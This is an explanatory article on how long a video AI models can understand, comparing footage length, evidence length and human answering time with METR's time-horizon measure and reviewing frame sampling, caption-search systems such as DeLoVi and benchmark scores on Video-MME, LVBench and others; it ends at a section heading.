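# How long a video can AI models understand, and is that length a time horizon?

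## What does it mean to say that a model understands an hour of video?

Long-video understanding is the area of AI research on models that take in a video lasting many minutes or hours and answer questions about it. These models are multimodal, meaning they accept images, and often sound, along with text. Most of them were developed from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they process a video much as those systems process a document. Software first converts the input into tokens, each representing a fragment of a word or a piece of an image, and the model computes its answer from all the tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take in at once. Images use up tokens quickly, so the model usually receives an hour of video as a selection of still frames.

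That selection can include very few frames. Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) built *Video-MME*, a widely used test with videos of up to an hour. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4V 10 frames per video and the later GPT-4o 384. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts far longer inputs, one frame for every two seconds of the longest videos. Ten frames spread evenly over an hour are about six minutes apart, so a model can miss much of what happens between them.

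Most of the evidence about understanding comes from video question answering, in which a model receives a video and a question about it, usually with several answer options. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *LongVideoBench*, give a typical case. Early in the video a woman in a red top, with a headband and a black backpack, comes down a hill with tall rocks, and the question asks what changes about her backpack. The options are:

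- A. A dark red jacket now hangs on it.
- B. Nothing has changed.
- C. A white jacket now hangs on it.
- D. A dark blue jacket now hangs on it.

The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The chance level is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. EgoSchema, a 2023 benchmark of three-minute clips, has five options per question, so its chance level is 20%. CG-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of longer videos, has about seven on average, so its chance level is near 14%. Raw scores therefore slightly overstate how much a model knows. A model that knows the answers to a third of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest scores 50%.

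In practice, saying that a model understands an hour of video means that it scores well above chance on some set of questions about hour-long videos. How much understanding this shows depends on the questions, and in particular on which length one has in mind.

### Four kinds of length

Suppose some friends film a weekend walk and edit the footage into a 60-minute film. At one point, a woman spends ten seconds tying a jacket to her backpack. The question is what colour the jacket is. A person with a video player can find the moment by dragging the slider and answer in three minutes.

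Footage length is the playing time of the recording, here 60 minutes. Claims about long video usually use this number because anyone can read it off the file. There is no agreed threshold for a long video. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets it at 10 minutes, whereas the long videos in Video-MME run for 30 to 60 minutes.

The calendar span is the time from the first to the last day of recording. For the walk, it is two days. The difference between the span and the amount of footage hardly matters for a single film, but it becomes large when someone wears a camera for an hour a day over a month, which produces 30 hours of footage with a span of 30 days. "A month of video" could mean either that recording or 720 hours of continuous film.

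The evidence length is the total playing time of the segments needed to answer the question, here ten seconds. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) makes this idea exact by defining a question's temporal certificate as the smallest set of sub-clips that is both necessary and sufficient to convince a human checker that the marked answer is correct, without the checker watching the rest. The certificate length is the sum of the lengths of those sub-clips. By convention, a certificate lasts at least 0.1 seconds, and annotators merge two pieces that are less than 5 seconds apart. The measure covers only how much a viewer must watch once somebody has pointed out the right passage, and deliberately leaves out the work of finding it. Mangalam and colleagues introduced it because they suspected that many tasks with long clips required watching only a short part of each clip. When they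 estimated certificates for 15 datasets, certificate length depended only weakly on clip length.

Later benchmarks support them. In the long videos of Video-MME, which average about 40 minutes, Fu and colleagues found a median certificate of 891 seconds. That is nearly 15 minutes, or roughly two fifths of the average length. The videos in CG-Bench average 27 minutes, but the passages marked as evidence for a question total about 23 seconds, which is under 2% of that length. The CG-Bench figure is if anything too high, because Chen and colleagues let annotators mark several short moments as one interval to save labour. Evidence length also varies within a single benchmark. The videos in LVBench typically run for more than an hour. *WorldMM* (2025), which presents a system for answering questions about long video, divides LVBench's questions into those that need under 30 seconds of video, up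 to 5 minutes, or more.

A certificate is the footage a person needs to see to be convinced that an answer is right, but a model may pick the right option from much less. The median certificate in EgoSchema is about 100 seconds long, yet the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that a model shown a single frame answers about 51% of the questions correctly.

The human answering time is how long a person with a video player needs to answer the question, here three minutes. It includes the time spent searching, which evidence length leaves out, and it is usually far shorter than the footage because people skip. Mangalam and colleagues measured something close to it. People who had less than one minute for each three-minute clip answered 67% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 68% with up to three minutes and 75% with no limit. A minute is less than the median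 certificate, so the people with the least time were presumably skimming and ruling out options, which made them somewhat less accurate. Hardly any benchmarks report human answering time, although all of them report footage length.

The four lengths for the question about the jacket are 60 minutes, two days, ten seconds and three minutes. A model that answers it correctly has handled all four, so someone reporting the result could truthfully quote any of them.

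### The 50% time horizon

Research on AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, has its own measure of length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. It uses 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool that simulates share trading run thirty times as fast.

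To measure a time horizon, researchers first time professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for a minority of tasks the researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Kwa and colleagues put it at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes such estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

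The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 it reads:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h the system's horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and p is one half; p is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one minute to two changes the bracket as much as going from one hour to two.

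The slope β governs how fast success falls away. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) shrink by a factor of e^β. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, which means that the odds fall by a factor of 1.8 per doubling. At a β of 0.25 they fall by only 1.28. (METR's 2026 analysis uses natural logarithms, and the same slope then comes out about 1.4 times as large.) For a system with a horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

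| Time a skilled person needs | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% | 68% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 56% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 44% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 32% |

When the slope β is shallow, the horizon is a poor guide to what the system will manage and is very hard to pin down. A system that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 5 hours if β is 0.6, about 47 hours if β is 0.25, and some 15,000 hours if β is 0.1. For this reason METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a comparison of nine benchmarks from July 2025, leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half of the models on it have a β below 0.25. It gives no horizon for video understanding because scores depended too weakly on the length of the video.

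Multiple-choice tests call for one more term. In the formula above, p sinks towards zero as tasks get longer, but on a four-option test no task is so hard that guessing fails more than three times in four. METR therefore added a chance term c, equal to 1/n for a question with n options and to zero for a free answer. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams, usually builds in such a floor like this:

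p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

With four answer options, the guessing rate c is 0.25, so the predicted score on a task as long as the model's 50% horizon is 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The length of video at which a model's raw score drops to 50% is therefore not its 50% horizon, even if the comparison is otherwise valid.

The horizon is measured in human working time. Readers often mistake it for the time an AI system can keep working, but the time the model takes does not enter the formula. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The human times are for people new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need longer than somebody already familiar with the project.

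For the question about the jacket, t in the formula is therefore three minutes. If someone used the 60 minutes of footage instead, and the same ratio held across the whole test, the horizon would come out twenty times too long.

The ratio may be steadier than this example suggests, or footage length may track difficulty for some other reason. One question is whether footage length can stand in for task length. That depends on whether people need more time, and models fail more often, as the video gets longer. The other question is how to interpret growth in footage length. Suppose the longest video a model can answer questions about rises from one hour to ten within a year, while the questions are still about ten-second events. A larger context window could produce that rise, and so could sampling frames less often. One could compute a doubling time from the two figures, as METR does for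 software tasks, but it would be unclear what ability that measured.

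## How do models take in hours of footage?

The number of tokens that a video takes up is a product of three factors:

tokens = frames per second × tokens per frame × seconds of footage

For long recordings the last factor is huge, so engineers have to cut one of the other two or replace the frames with something smaller, such as text. Each method loses a different kind of information. Some methods also let a system accept footage of any length, even though the model itself handles no more than before.

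### The whole video in the context window

The most direct method is to take frames at a fixed rate, often one per second, and give the model all of them. A test in *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (Rege, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how many tokens this uses. The footage came from EgoLife, a dataset recorded by six people who wore camera glasses while living together for a week. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a context window of one million tokens, was given 3,000 frames from one person's week and a transcript of the speech. The input averaged 807,000 tokens, or about 270 per frame including the transcript, so the images alone used somewhat fewer.

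At one frame per second, an hour of video needs 1 × 270 × 3,600 = 972,000 tokens, which almost fills the window. The person's whole week, about 50 hours of footage, would need 48.6 million tokens at the same rate, or 49 windows.

The limit of about an hour depends on the settings. Two hours fit if the software shrinks each image until it uses half as many tokens, or if it samples one frame every two seconds, but neither change makes the model better at following events.

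At one frame per second, the model mostly loses fast movement, such as a card trick or a ball crossing a line. Shrinking the images removes small details, such as the text on a label. The length of the input is also a problem. In *Small Vision-Language Models are Smart Compressors for Long Video Understanding*, Fei, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to an effect that researchers call "lost in the middle", in which models often fail to retrieve a few relevant pieces of evidence from a very long input. This can happen even when the whole video fits into the context window.

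### A few hundred frames at equal intervals

Uniform sampling fixes the number of frames in advance. At 270 tokens each, 256 frames take about 69,000 tokens whether the video lasts an hour or a week. The gap between frames grows with the length of the video, from 14 seconds for one hour to nearly 12 minutes for fifty hours.

How much this matters depends on how long the relevant event lasts. If an event of d seconds starts at a random moment and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is d/g, or 100% if the event lasts longer than the gap. For a ten-second event, such as the woman tying the jacket to her backpack, the figures are:

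| Frames | Gap over 1 hour | Chance of a frame showing the event | Gap over 50 hours | Chance of a frame showing the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 56 seconds | 18% | 47 minutes | 0.4% |
| 256 | 14 seconds | 71% | 12 minutes | 1.4% |
| 768 | 4.7 seconds | 100% | 3.9 minutes | 4.3% |
| 3,000 | 1.2 seconds | 100% | 1 minute | 17% |

Even these percentages overstate how well the method works, because one frame may show the jacket but cannot show the order in which two things happened. Sparse sampling is much better at capturing long-lasting states. A model that sees one frame every 12 minutes can probably still tell that the group spent the afternoon in a kitchen.

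*QCA* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of equally spaced frames missing the answer. The model is asked who passes by on the right of a machine that a man in a blue shirt is operating beside a white wall. A dog does, but only briefly, and none of the frames shows it. The model answered wrongly, although it would have had no trouble recognising a dog.

### Choosing frames for the question and compressing them

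A system that knows the question can choose frames that are likely to help answer it. Peng and colleagues' method, QCA, starts with one candidate frame per second and cuts the video into 12 equal segments. It scores each segment on how well its frames match the question, as measured by a separate model that compares images with text, and on how much they differ from one another and from the rest of the video. Segments with higher scores get more of the available frames. Within each segment, QCA keeps the frame that best matches the question and discards candidates that match less than 70% as well. It then repeatedly adds the remaining frame that looks least like those it has already chosen.

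On LVBench, choosing frames this way raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 43.8% with 64 evenly spaced frames to 51.8% with 64 chosen ones. Even with only 16 chosen frames, the model scored 46.3%. The method helped less on LongVideoBench, where 16 chosen frames scored 62.7%, just under the 63.1% for 64 evenly spaced frames.

However, relevance alone is a poor guide for choosing frames. Peng and colleagues also tried taking the frames that best matched the question. On Video-MME, this did slightly worse than uniform sampling with all three models they tested, presumably because the chosen frames crowded around one moment and left out the context. Matching can also be hard when a question, such as "Why did she turn back?", mentions almost nothing that a single frame can show.

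Choosing frames also takes time, because the system has to compare the question with every candidate frame. Peng and colleagues report 0.6 seconds for 128 candidates and 1.2 seconds for 1,024. Fifty hours of video at one frame per second yields 180,000 candidates, which would take about two minutes if the time kept growing at the same rate.

Compression instead keeps more frames and uses fewer tokens for each. The simpler methods average neighbouring parts of an image or drop tokens that resemble others, regardless of the question. A comparison by Peng and colleagues shows that the gain can be small. A pruning method called ForestPrune discarded three quarters of the tokens from 256 frames, leaving as many as 64 full frames would use. The model then scored 64.2% on Video-MME, against 64.4% with 64 uncompressed frames. On MLVU, a benchmark with videos of 3 minutes to 2 hours, the score rose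 from 70.8% to 72.5%.

Tempo, a system described by Fei and colleagues, compresses a video based on the question being asked. A small vision-language model takes the frames of each segment along with the question and condenses them into a short series of tokens for a larger language model, which gives the answer. The system also scores each segment's relevance from 0 to 1, using the difference between the strength of the small model's "yes" and that of its "no". Relevant segments get up to 16 tokens per frame, while irrelevant ones get about half a token per frame, or four tokens for the whole segment, to mark their place in the sequence of events.

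In this way Tempo fits 1,024 frames into about 8,000 tokens, compared with 276,000 at 270 tokens per frame. At one frame per second, a one-million-token window could in principle hold 17 hours of video at Tempo's rate of 16 tokens per frame, and 23 days at half a token. But four tokens for a whole segment can hardly record more than the type of scene. If the small model wrongly judges a segment irrelevant, the larger model never receives its details. The compression also depends on the question, so the small model has to process the whole video again for each new question.

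### Replacing the footage with captions

For recordings of several days, most systems turn the video into text. Software cuts it into short clips, a vision-language model writes a caption for each, and the captions go into a searchable store, usually with a transcript of what people said. This caption memory takes a long time to build, but the system can reuse it for any number of questions.

Captions can miss details that a question later depends on, because the model writes them before it knows the question. If a caption says only that a woman adjusts her backpack on a hillside, no later search of the text can recover the colour of her jacket. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand*, measured this loss first on still images. A model that saw the images answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and one that had only captions answered 77.2%.

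Results are more mixed for long films and television episodes. Cai and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B either frames from the video or a caption for every 60 seconds. The model was less accurate with captions than with frames at following changes in a character's appearance (53.5% against 70.5%) and at tracking a character's actions (53.1% against 67.0%). It was more accurate with captions at putting events in order (56.5% against 48.4%) and, by about five points, at recognising changes of scene. Timed captions already give the order of events, which the model has to work out when it is given several hundred frames.

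One remedy is to keep the footage and return to it when the text is not enough. The system that Cai and colleagues built first tries to answer from captions. If it is not confident, it reads more detailed captions of the most promising event, then fetches a few frames if the question depends on something visual. On Video-MME it scored 67.5% using an average of 5.8 frames per question, and 65.3% without any frames. The same Qwen model scored 75.9% when it received 768 frames directly, so the system used far fewer frames but was less accurate. Longer captions did not close the gap, and a bigger captioning model lowered accuracy on the long videos from 63.6% to 61.0%. Cai and colleagues attribute that drop to wordier descriptions overloading the model that read them.

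### Finding the right caption

A week of footage yields thousands of captions, so the answer depends heavily on which ones the search returns. The method that takes the least compute ranks captions by their similarity to the question, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Because the software processes the question and each caption separately, it tends to return everything on the right topic. For example, someone who has lost a spare key wants the moment when they put it down, but a similarity search may return every clip with a key in it.

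A language model can read the question and the captions together and judge which captions help, but this uses far more tokens than searching by keyword. Rege and colleagues compared the two methods in their own system, in which a planning model searches frames, transcripts and a database of who interacted with whom. They tested it on EgoLifeQA, a set of 500 four-option questions about the glasses footage. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system used 571,000 tokens per question in total and answered 50.7% correctly when a language model searched the transcripts. Keyword search reduced token use to 172,000 and accuracy to 43.9%. Searching a memory does not always use fewer tokens than filling the context window. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system used 880,000 tokens per question, compared with 807,000 for giving the model 3,000 frames directly.

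Many of these systems work as agents, in which the model sends a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In *VMSA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) allow up to ten rounds of this over written records of clips, people and longer episodes. Their agent also has a tool for inspecting the original footage, but they switched it off for the week-long tests to save money, so the agent worked only from text in those tests.

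A scoring model is a compromise between the two kinds of search. It takes in the question and a caption together, as a language model does, but it returns only a number, so it is much faster and uses much less compute than a model that writes out its reasoning.

### DeLoVi, step by step

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, built a system called DeLoVi around such a scoring model. Its basic version, DeLoVi-S, works as follows:

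1. Software cuts the video into clips of 10 seconds for videos of about an hour and 30 seconds for longer ones.
2. A vision-language model captions each clip, and a speech recogniser adds what people said. For the EgoLife footage, Zhang and colleagues used the captions and transcripts that came with the dataset.
3. The scoring model compares every caption with the question and estimates how likely it is to belong to each of four levels, from 0 (different people, places and activities) to 3 (the very moment, with the detail needed). The score is the expected level divided by three: (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃) / 3, where p₁ is the probability of level 1, and so on.
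4. The 100 captions with the highest scores go to a language model, in order of time and with their timestamps.
5. The language model answers from those captions.

In one example, on the sixth day and after 41 hours of footage, the system is asked what colour power bank the wearer of the glasses used last. The top-ranked caption, with a score of 0.94, describes the wearer picking up a black power bank that morning. The caption for the right moment, 23 minutes before the question, came second with 0.93. The language model received both captions with their times and answered correctly. The example is somewhat easy, since the power bank was black both times, but it shows why the ranking need not be perfect. The method does depend on the captions being detailed enough. If the captioning model had left out the colour, the captions would not have contained the answer.

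Scoring every caption on EgoLifeQA takes 1.05 million input tokens per question, more than an hour of video takes at one frame per second. These tokens don't have to fit in one context window, because the scoring model receives one caption at a time. To find a search that uses fewer tokens, Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, spend 30 rounds rewriting the programs that store and search the captions. They kept the version that was most accurate on a separate set of questions.

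The result, DeLoVi-E, stores summaries in a tree that groups clips into 3-minute windows, windows into hours, and hours into days. The scoring model picks the most promising day, then an hour within it, then a window. The language model tries to answer from the clips in that window and gives a confidence score. If the score is above 0.8, the search usually ends. Otherwise, a keyword search produces a shortlist from the entire video, the scoring model ranks it, and the language model tries again with more clips. For a question on the sixth day about what should go into a housemate's room, the search went straight to a three-minute window late on the second day in which she described her plans, and it needed only one call to the language model.

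On EgoLifeQA, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the language model, the two versions compare as follows:

| Per question | Scoring every caption (DeLoVi-S) | Tree search (DeLoVi-E) |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, average | 1.05 million | 36,200 |
| Input tokens, under 10 hours of footage | 0.25 million | 26,700 |
| Input tokens, over 40 hours of footage | 2.06 million | 44,000 |
| Cost, average | 4.67 cents | 0.21 cents |
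| Time, average | 8.1 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

The computation needed to score every caption grows in proportion to the length of the footage. The tree search needs about two thirds more computation for the longest recordings than for the shortest, but it is three percentage points less accurate than scoring every caption.

These figures leave out the tokens used to build the memory. That omission is reasonable for an assistant that answers questions about the same recording for months, but less so for someone with a single question. At 270 tokens per frame and one frame per second, captioning fifty hours would take 48.6 million tokens. Divided among the 500 questions in EgoLifeQA, that is 97,000 tokens per question, well over twice what the tree search uses. A captioning model that takes in frames at low resolution, like the one in DeLoVi, would use fewer tokens, but DeLoVi-E also needs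 tokens to write the summaries for its tree.

To see how much the scoring model contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced it in DeLoVi-S with three standard search methods and kept everything else the same. Hit@K is the share of questions for which at least one of the top K clips covers the marked evidence.

| Search method | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Hit@100 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 9.6% | 29.4% | 54.0% | 65.2% |
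| Embedding similarity | 13.6% | 37.0% | 64.0% | 70.2% |
| Reranker | 20.2% | 48.4% | 69.8% | 71.6% |
| Scoring model | 24.2% | 52.6% | 75.0% | 72.6% |

The reranker is an older type of model that also reads the question and the caption together. The scoring model finds the evidence more often than the reranker, but it answers just five more questions correctly out of 500, or one percentage point, which is too few to say that it is better. Its lead over a search for shared words is more reliable, at 7.4 points.

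Even the best search ranks the right clip first for only about a quarter of the questions. This is workable because the language model receives 100 captions, which together describe 50 minutes of footage. For about another quarter of the questions, none of the 100 captions covers the marked evidence, so the language model has to guess or rely on hints from other clips. Finding a relevant clip doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since counting how often something happened may require five moments when the search has found only one.

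### Whose reach is it?

In one test, DeLoVi answers questions about recordings that average 105.6 hours, but none of its models processes a long video. The captioning model works on clips of at most 30 seconds. The scoring model in the exhaustive version receives one caption at a time. GPT-6 Luna, which gives the answer, receives only text, about 18,000 tokens per question on EgoLifeQA. The system as a whole covers the long recordings, mostly through its index, so this evidence doesn't show that GPT-6 Luna understands a hundred hours of video.

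The distinction is less sharp for systems that can fetch frames, like the one by Cai and colleagues, because the answering model looks at some of the footage. Gemini does the whole task itself from 3,000 frames, though it sees only one moment per minute. All three kinds of system can receive a score on footage of the same length. Going from ten hours to fifty gives DeLoVi five times as many captions to store and makes searching them harder, but each clip is still 30 seconds long.

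## How well do models answer questions about videos of about an hour?

In 2026 the search system DeLoVi correctly answered 87% of the questions about the long videos in Video-MME. GPT-5 scored 74% from evenly spaced frames, and the best model of 2024 scored 67%. Some other tests with videos of this length are much harder. On LVOmniBench, where models have to combine sound and pictures, no open model scored more than about 36%. To interpret these scores, readers need to know how the questions were created and what each system received along with the video.

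### How researchers made the tests

Video-MME has 900 YouTube videos, divided equally into short (under 2 minutes), medium (4 to 15 minutes) and long (30 to 60 minutes). Fu and colleagues had researchers in the field watch each video in full and write three questions about it, each with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A second person then checked every question. One question asks for the date of departure on a trip. The model has to work it out from the picture, which shows that day one was 31 May 2021, and the speech, which mentions Yosemite National Park.

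The question about the jacket on the backpack comes from LongVideoBench. Its questions describe a moment in the video, then ask about something in that moment or how the moment relates to others. Wu and colleagues trained annotators to write the questions. Each has three or four wrong options, so random guessing would score between 20% and 25%. Two more people reviewed each annotator's work and revised about a fifth of it.

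MLVU combines nine tasks. *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) lists seven of them, grouped by how much of the video they depend on. Naming the topic or spotting an anomaly depends on the whole video, a plot question depends on a single detail, and counting how often an action occurs depends on several details. *FrameMind* (2025) reports that some of the questions are multiple-choice and others require a free-form answer.

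HourVideo (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings by people who wore cameras while they cooked, cleaned or shopped. GPT-4 drafted most of the questions from written descriptions of the footage. People spent over 800 hours choosing videos and correcting the drafts, and they wrote about 5% of the questions themselves, mainly those about causes, room layouts and routes. A typical question is how long after starting to eat pizza the wearer threw away the box. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

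For *LVBench*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) chose videos of at least half an hour, including sports matches, documentaries and sitcoms. They selected videos in which all the essential information is visible, so a model should not need the sound. Annotators watched each video in full and spread their questions over its whole length. One question is why player number 4 in white pushed down player number 17 in purple. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

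| Test | Videos | Length | Average length | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, all | 900 | 11 seconds to 1 hour | 17 minutes | 2,700 |
| Video-MME, long | 300 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 41 minutes | 900 |
| LongVideoBench | 3,763 | 8 seconds to 1 hour | 8 minutes | 6,678 |
| MLVU | 1,730 | 3 minutes to 2 hours | 15 minutes | 3,102 |
| HourVideo | 500 | 20 minutes to 2 hours | 46 minutes | 12,976 |
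| LVBench | 103 | 30 minutes or more | 68 minutes | 1,549 |

Only LVBench has videos that average over an hour. An overall score on Video-MME or LongVideoBench mostly reflects performance on much shorter clips. Even the longest group in LongVideoBench, with videos of 15 minutes to an hour, averages about 23 minutes.

### Scores on Video-MME and LVBench since 2024

When Fu and colleagues published the first Video-MME results in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the long videos, answering 67.4% of questions correctly from frames alone. GPT-4o scored 65.3%, GPT-4V 53.5%, and the best open model, VILA-1.5, 50.8%.

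Subtitles raised Gemini's score by ten points, to 77.4%. Gemini received all the subtitles, which average about 6,500 words for a long video. The other models received only the subtitles that appeared with the frames they were shown. GPT-4V received ten subtitles, and its score rose by only 3.4 points. A full transcript therefore makes the test considerably easier.

The table shows these early results alongside later ones from Wang and colleagues, who have added newer models to their comparison, and from Zhang and colleagues, who built DeLoVi. The year refers to the model or, for DeLoVi, the search system.

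| Year | Model or system | Video-MME, long | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, frames only | 67.4% | 33.1% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, frames and subtitles | 77.4% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, frames only | 65.3% | 48.9% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, frames and subtitles | 72.1% | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one frame per second | – | 67.4% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, uniform sampling | 55.7% | 57.0% |
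| 2025 | GPT-5, uniform sampling | 74.3% | 60.4% |
| 2026 | DeLoVi-S with GPT-5 | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| 2026 | DeLoVi-S with GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% | 78.2% |

The number of frames a model receives seems to affect its score. On Video-MME, Gemini 2.5 Pro with uniform sampling scores nearly 12 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro did a year earlier. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at understanding video. Gemini 1.5 Pro received more than 1,200 frames for a video of average length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro presumably received far fewer. On LVBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores ten points higher with one frame per second than with uniform sampling. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of frames directly, accuracy rose most between 50 frames and one frame per second.

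GPT-5's 74.3% may therefore understate what the model could do with more frames. Its lead over GPT-4o is also unclear, because the table by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show whether GPT-5 had subtitles. The lead is 9 points if GPT-5 worked from frames alone, but only about 2 if it had subtitles.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 33.1% on LVBench understates the model's ability. In 20.9% of cases, it gave an answer that was not among the options, such as that none of them was correct. When it did choose an option, it was right about 42% of the time. Its public interface also accepted at most an hour of video, less than the average length in LVBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's higher score of 67.4% may therefore be partly because it follows instructions better and accepts longer videos.

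DeLoVi scores highest, and a comparison with GPT-5 roughly shows why. When GPT-5 answered the questions, switching from evenly spaced frames to DeLoVi-S added 3.5 points on Video-MME and 9.7 on LVBench. The switch also brought in captions written by the newer GPT-6 Luna and a transcript of the speech, so the search may not account for the whole gain. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol added another 9.2 points on Video-MME and 8.1 on LVBench. The search picks the same captions whichever model answers, so this second gain came from the new model making better use of them.

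A system hardly needs to search an hour of video, because the 360 captions it produces fit easily into a context window. DeLoVi-S still keeps only 100 of them. With GPT-6 Luna, it scored 74.6% on Video-MME and 66.8% on LVBench, while SiLVR, an older method that also turns the video into text, scored 78.7% and 69.6%. Discarding captions may hurt accuracy more than it helps at this length, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

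Open models have also improved. The small Qwen3-VL-8B scores 61.0% on the long videos of Video-MME and 48.3% on LVBench with uniform sampling, compared with 65.3% and 48.9% for GPT-4o in 2024.

### LongVideoBench, MLVU and HourVideo

GPT-4o had the highest score on LongVideoBench in 2024, with 66.7% overall and 61.6% on questions about the longest videos, using up to 256 frames and subtitles. Wu and colleagues found that scores rose with more frames here too. On the validation questions about the longest videos, GPT-4o scored 36.0% with one frame, 52.2% with 16 and 60.9% with 256.

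GPT-4o correctly answered 76.8% of the questions about an event in a described scene, but only 44.3% of those that required it to put several scenes in order. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the ordering questions, with 55.2%, but worse overall.

GPT-4o scored 62.0% on the validation set in 2024 with at most 64 frames per video. Qwen3-VL-8B scored a similar 63.1% with 64 evenly spaced frames in the 2026 tests of QCA. The two tests may have treated subtitles differently, so we can conclude at most that a small open model has roughly caught up with the leading commercial model of two years earlier.

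MLVU has two sets of questions that differ in difficulty, so scores should name the set used. *Training-free Uncertainty Guidance for Complex Visual Tasks with MLLMs* (2025) lists 2,593 development questions and 509 test questions. *Task-Aware KV Compression For Cost-Effective Long Video Understanding* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scores 64.6% on the development set and 54.9% on the test set, while Video-CCAM, a smaller open model, scores 58.5% and 42.9%. Comparing one system's development score with another's test score could make the first system appear to gain ten points or more.

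Models scored much lower on HourVideo in 2024. Chandrasegaran and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one frame every two seconds, and it answered 37.3% of the questions correctly. Guessing gives 20%, so a model could match that score by reliably answering about a fifth of the questions and guessing on the rest. GPT-4 received captions instead, one for each minute of video. It scored 25.7% with captions by GPT-4V and 22.3%, hardly better than guessing, with captions by the open model LLaVA-NeXT.

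The question selection probably lowered GPT-4's scores somewhat, because the researchers removed every question that GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly, even by luck, without seeing the video. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so these results do not show how current models would do.

### An hour's walk through a city

Google DeepMind runs a yearly challenge for video models called the Perception Test. *Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira and colleagues, 2024) describes 1h-walk, a small test added that year. Its ten videos each last an hour or more and show a walk through a city, with natural sound and no commentary.

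The organisers wanted questions that nobody could answer from one short clip, and found these hard to write. They first asked people to watch a whole video and propose questions that needed one, two or more separate segments, then removed any that could be answered from a single frame or very short clip. In a second round, people marked every occurrence of an event, such as crossing a bridge or passing a clock tower, and the organisers wrote questions using the timestamps. One question is how many times the person walks past an H&M, and another is how much time passes between two crossings of the Ponte della Paglia in Venice.

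The competition has 70 questions with five options each. The organisers set aside 11 to check that entries worked, leaving 59 test questions about seven videos. In 2024 the winning team answered 26 correctly (44.1%) and the runner-up answered 22. The winner ran Gemini over each video in windows of up to 30 minutes, using earlier windows as context for later ones.

A year later, the winner answered 46 questions correctly (78.0%) and the runner-up 39 (66.1%). *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that both teams had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption short segments and then reason step by step. As with DeLoVi, no model had to process the whole hour of video at once.

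The test has only 59 questions, so chance can noticeably affect the scores. Treating the questions as a random sample gives 95% intervals of about 66% to 87% for the 2025 winner and about 32% to 57% for the 2024 winner. The improvement from 2024 to 2025 is therefore very likely real, but the lead of seven questions over the runner-up could be luck. The intervals are, if anything, too narrow, because several questions share each video. Teams could also submit up to 30 sets of answers to the test, which favours a method that happens to suit these questions.

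People answered the same questions with 99.6% accuracy, with ten participants per question. Each participant answered a batch of 27 questions in 3 hours and 50 minutes on average, or about eight and a half minutes per question, for videos of an hour or more.

### Questions that need sound as well as pictures

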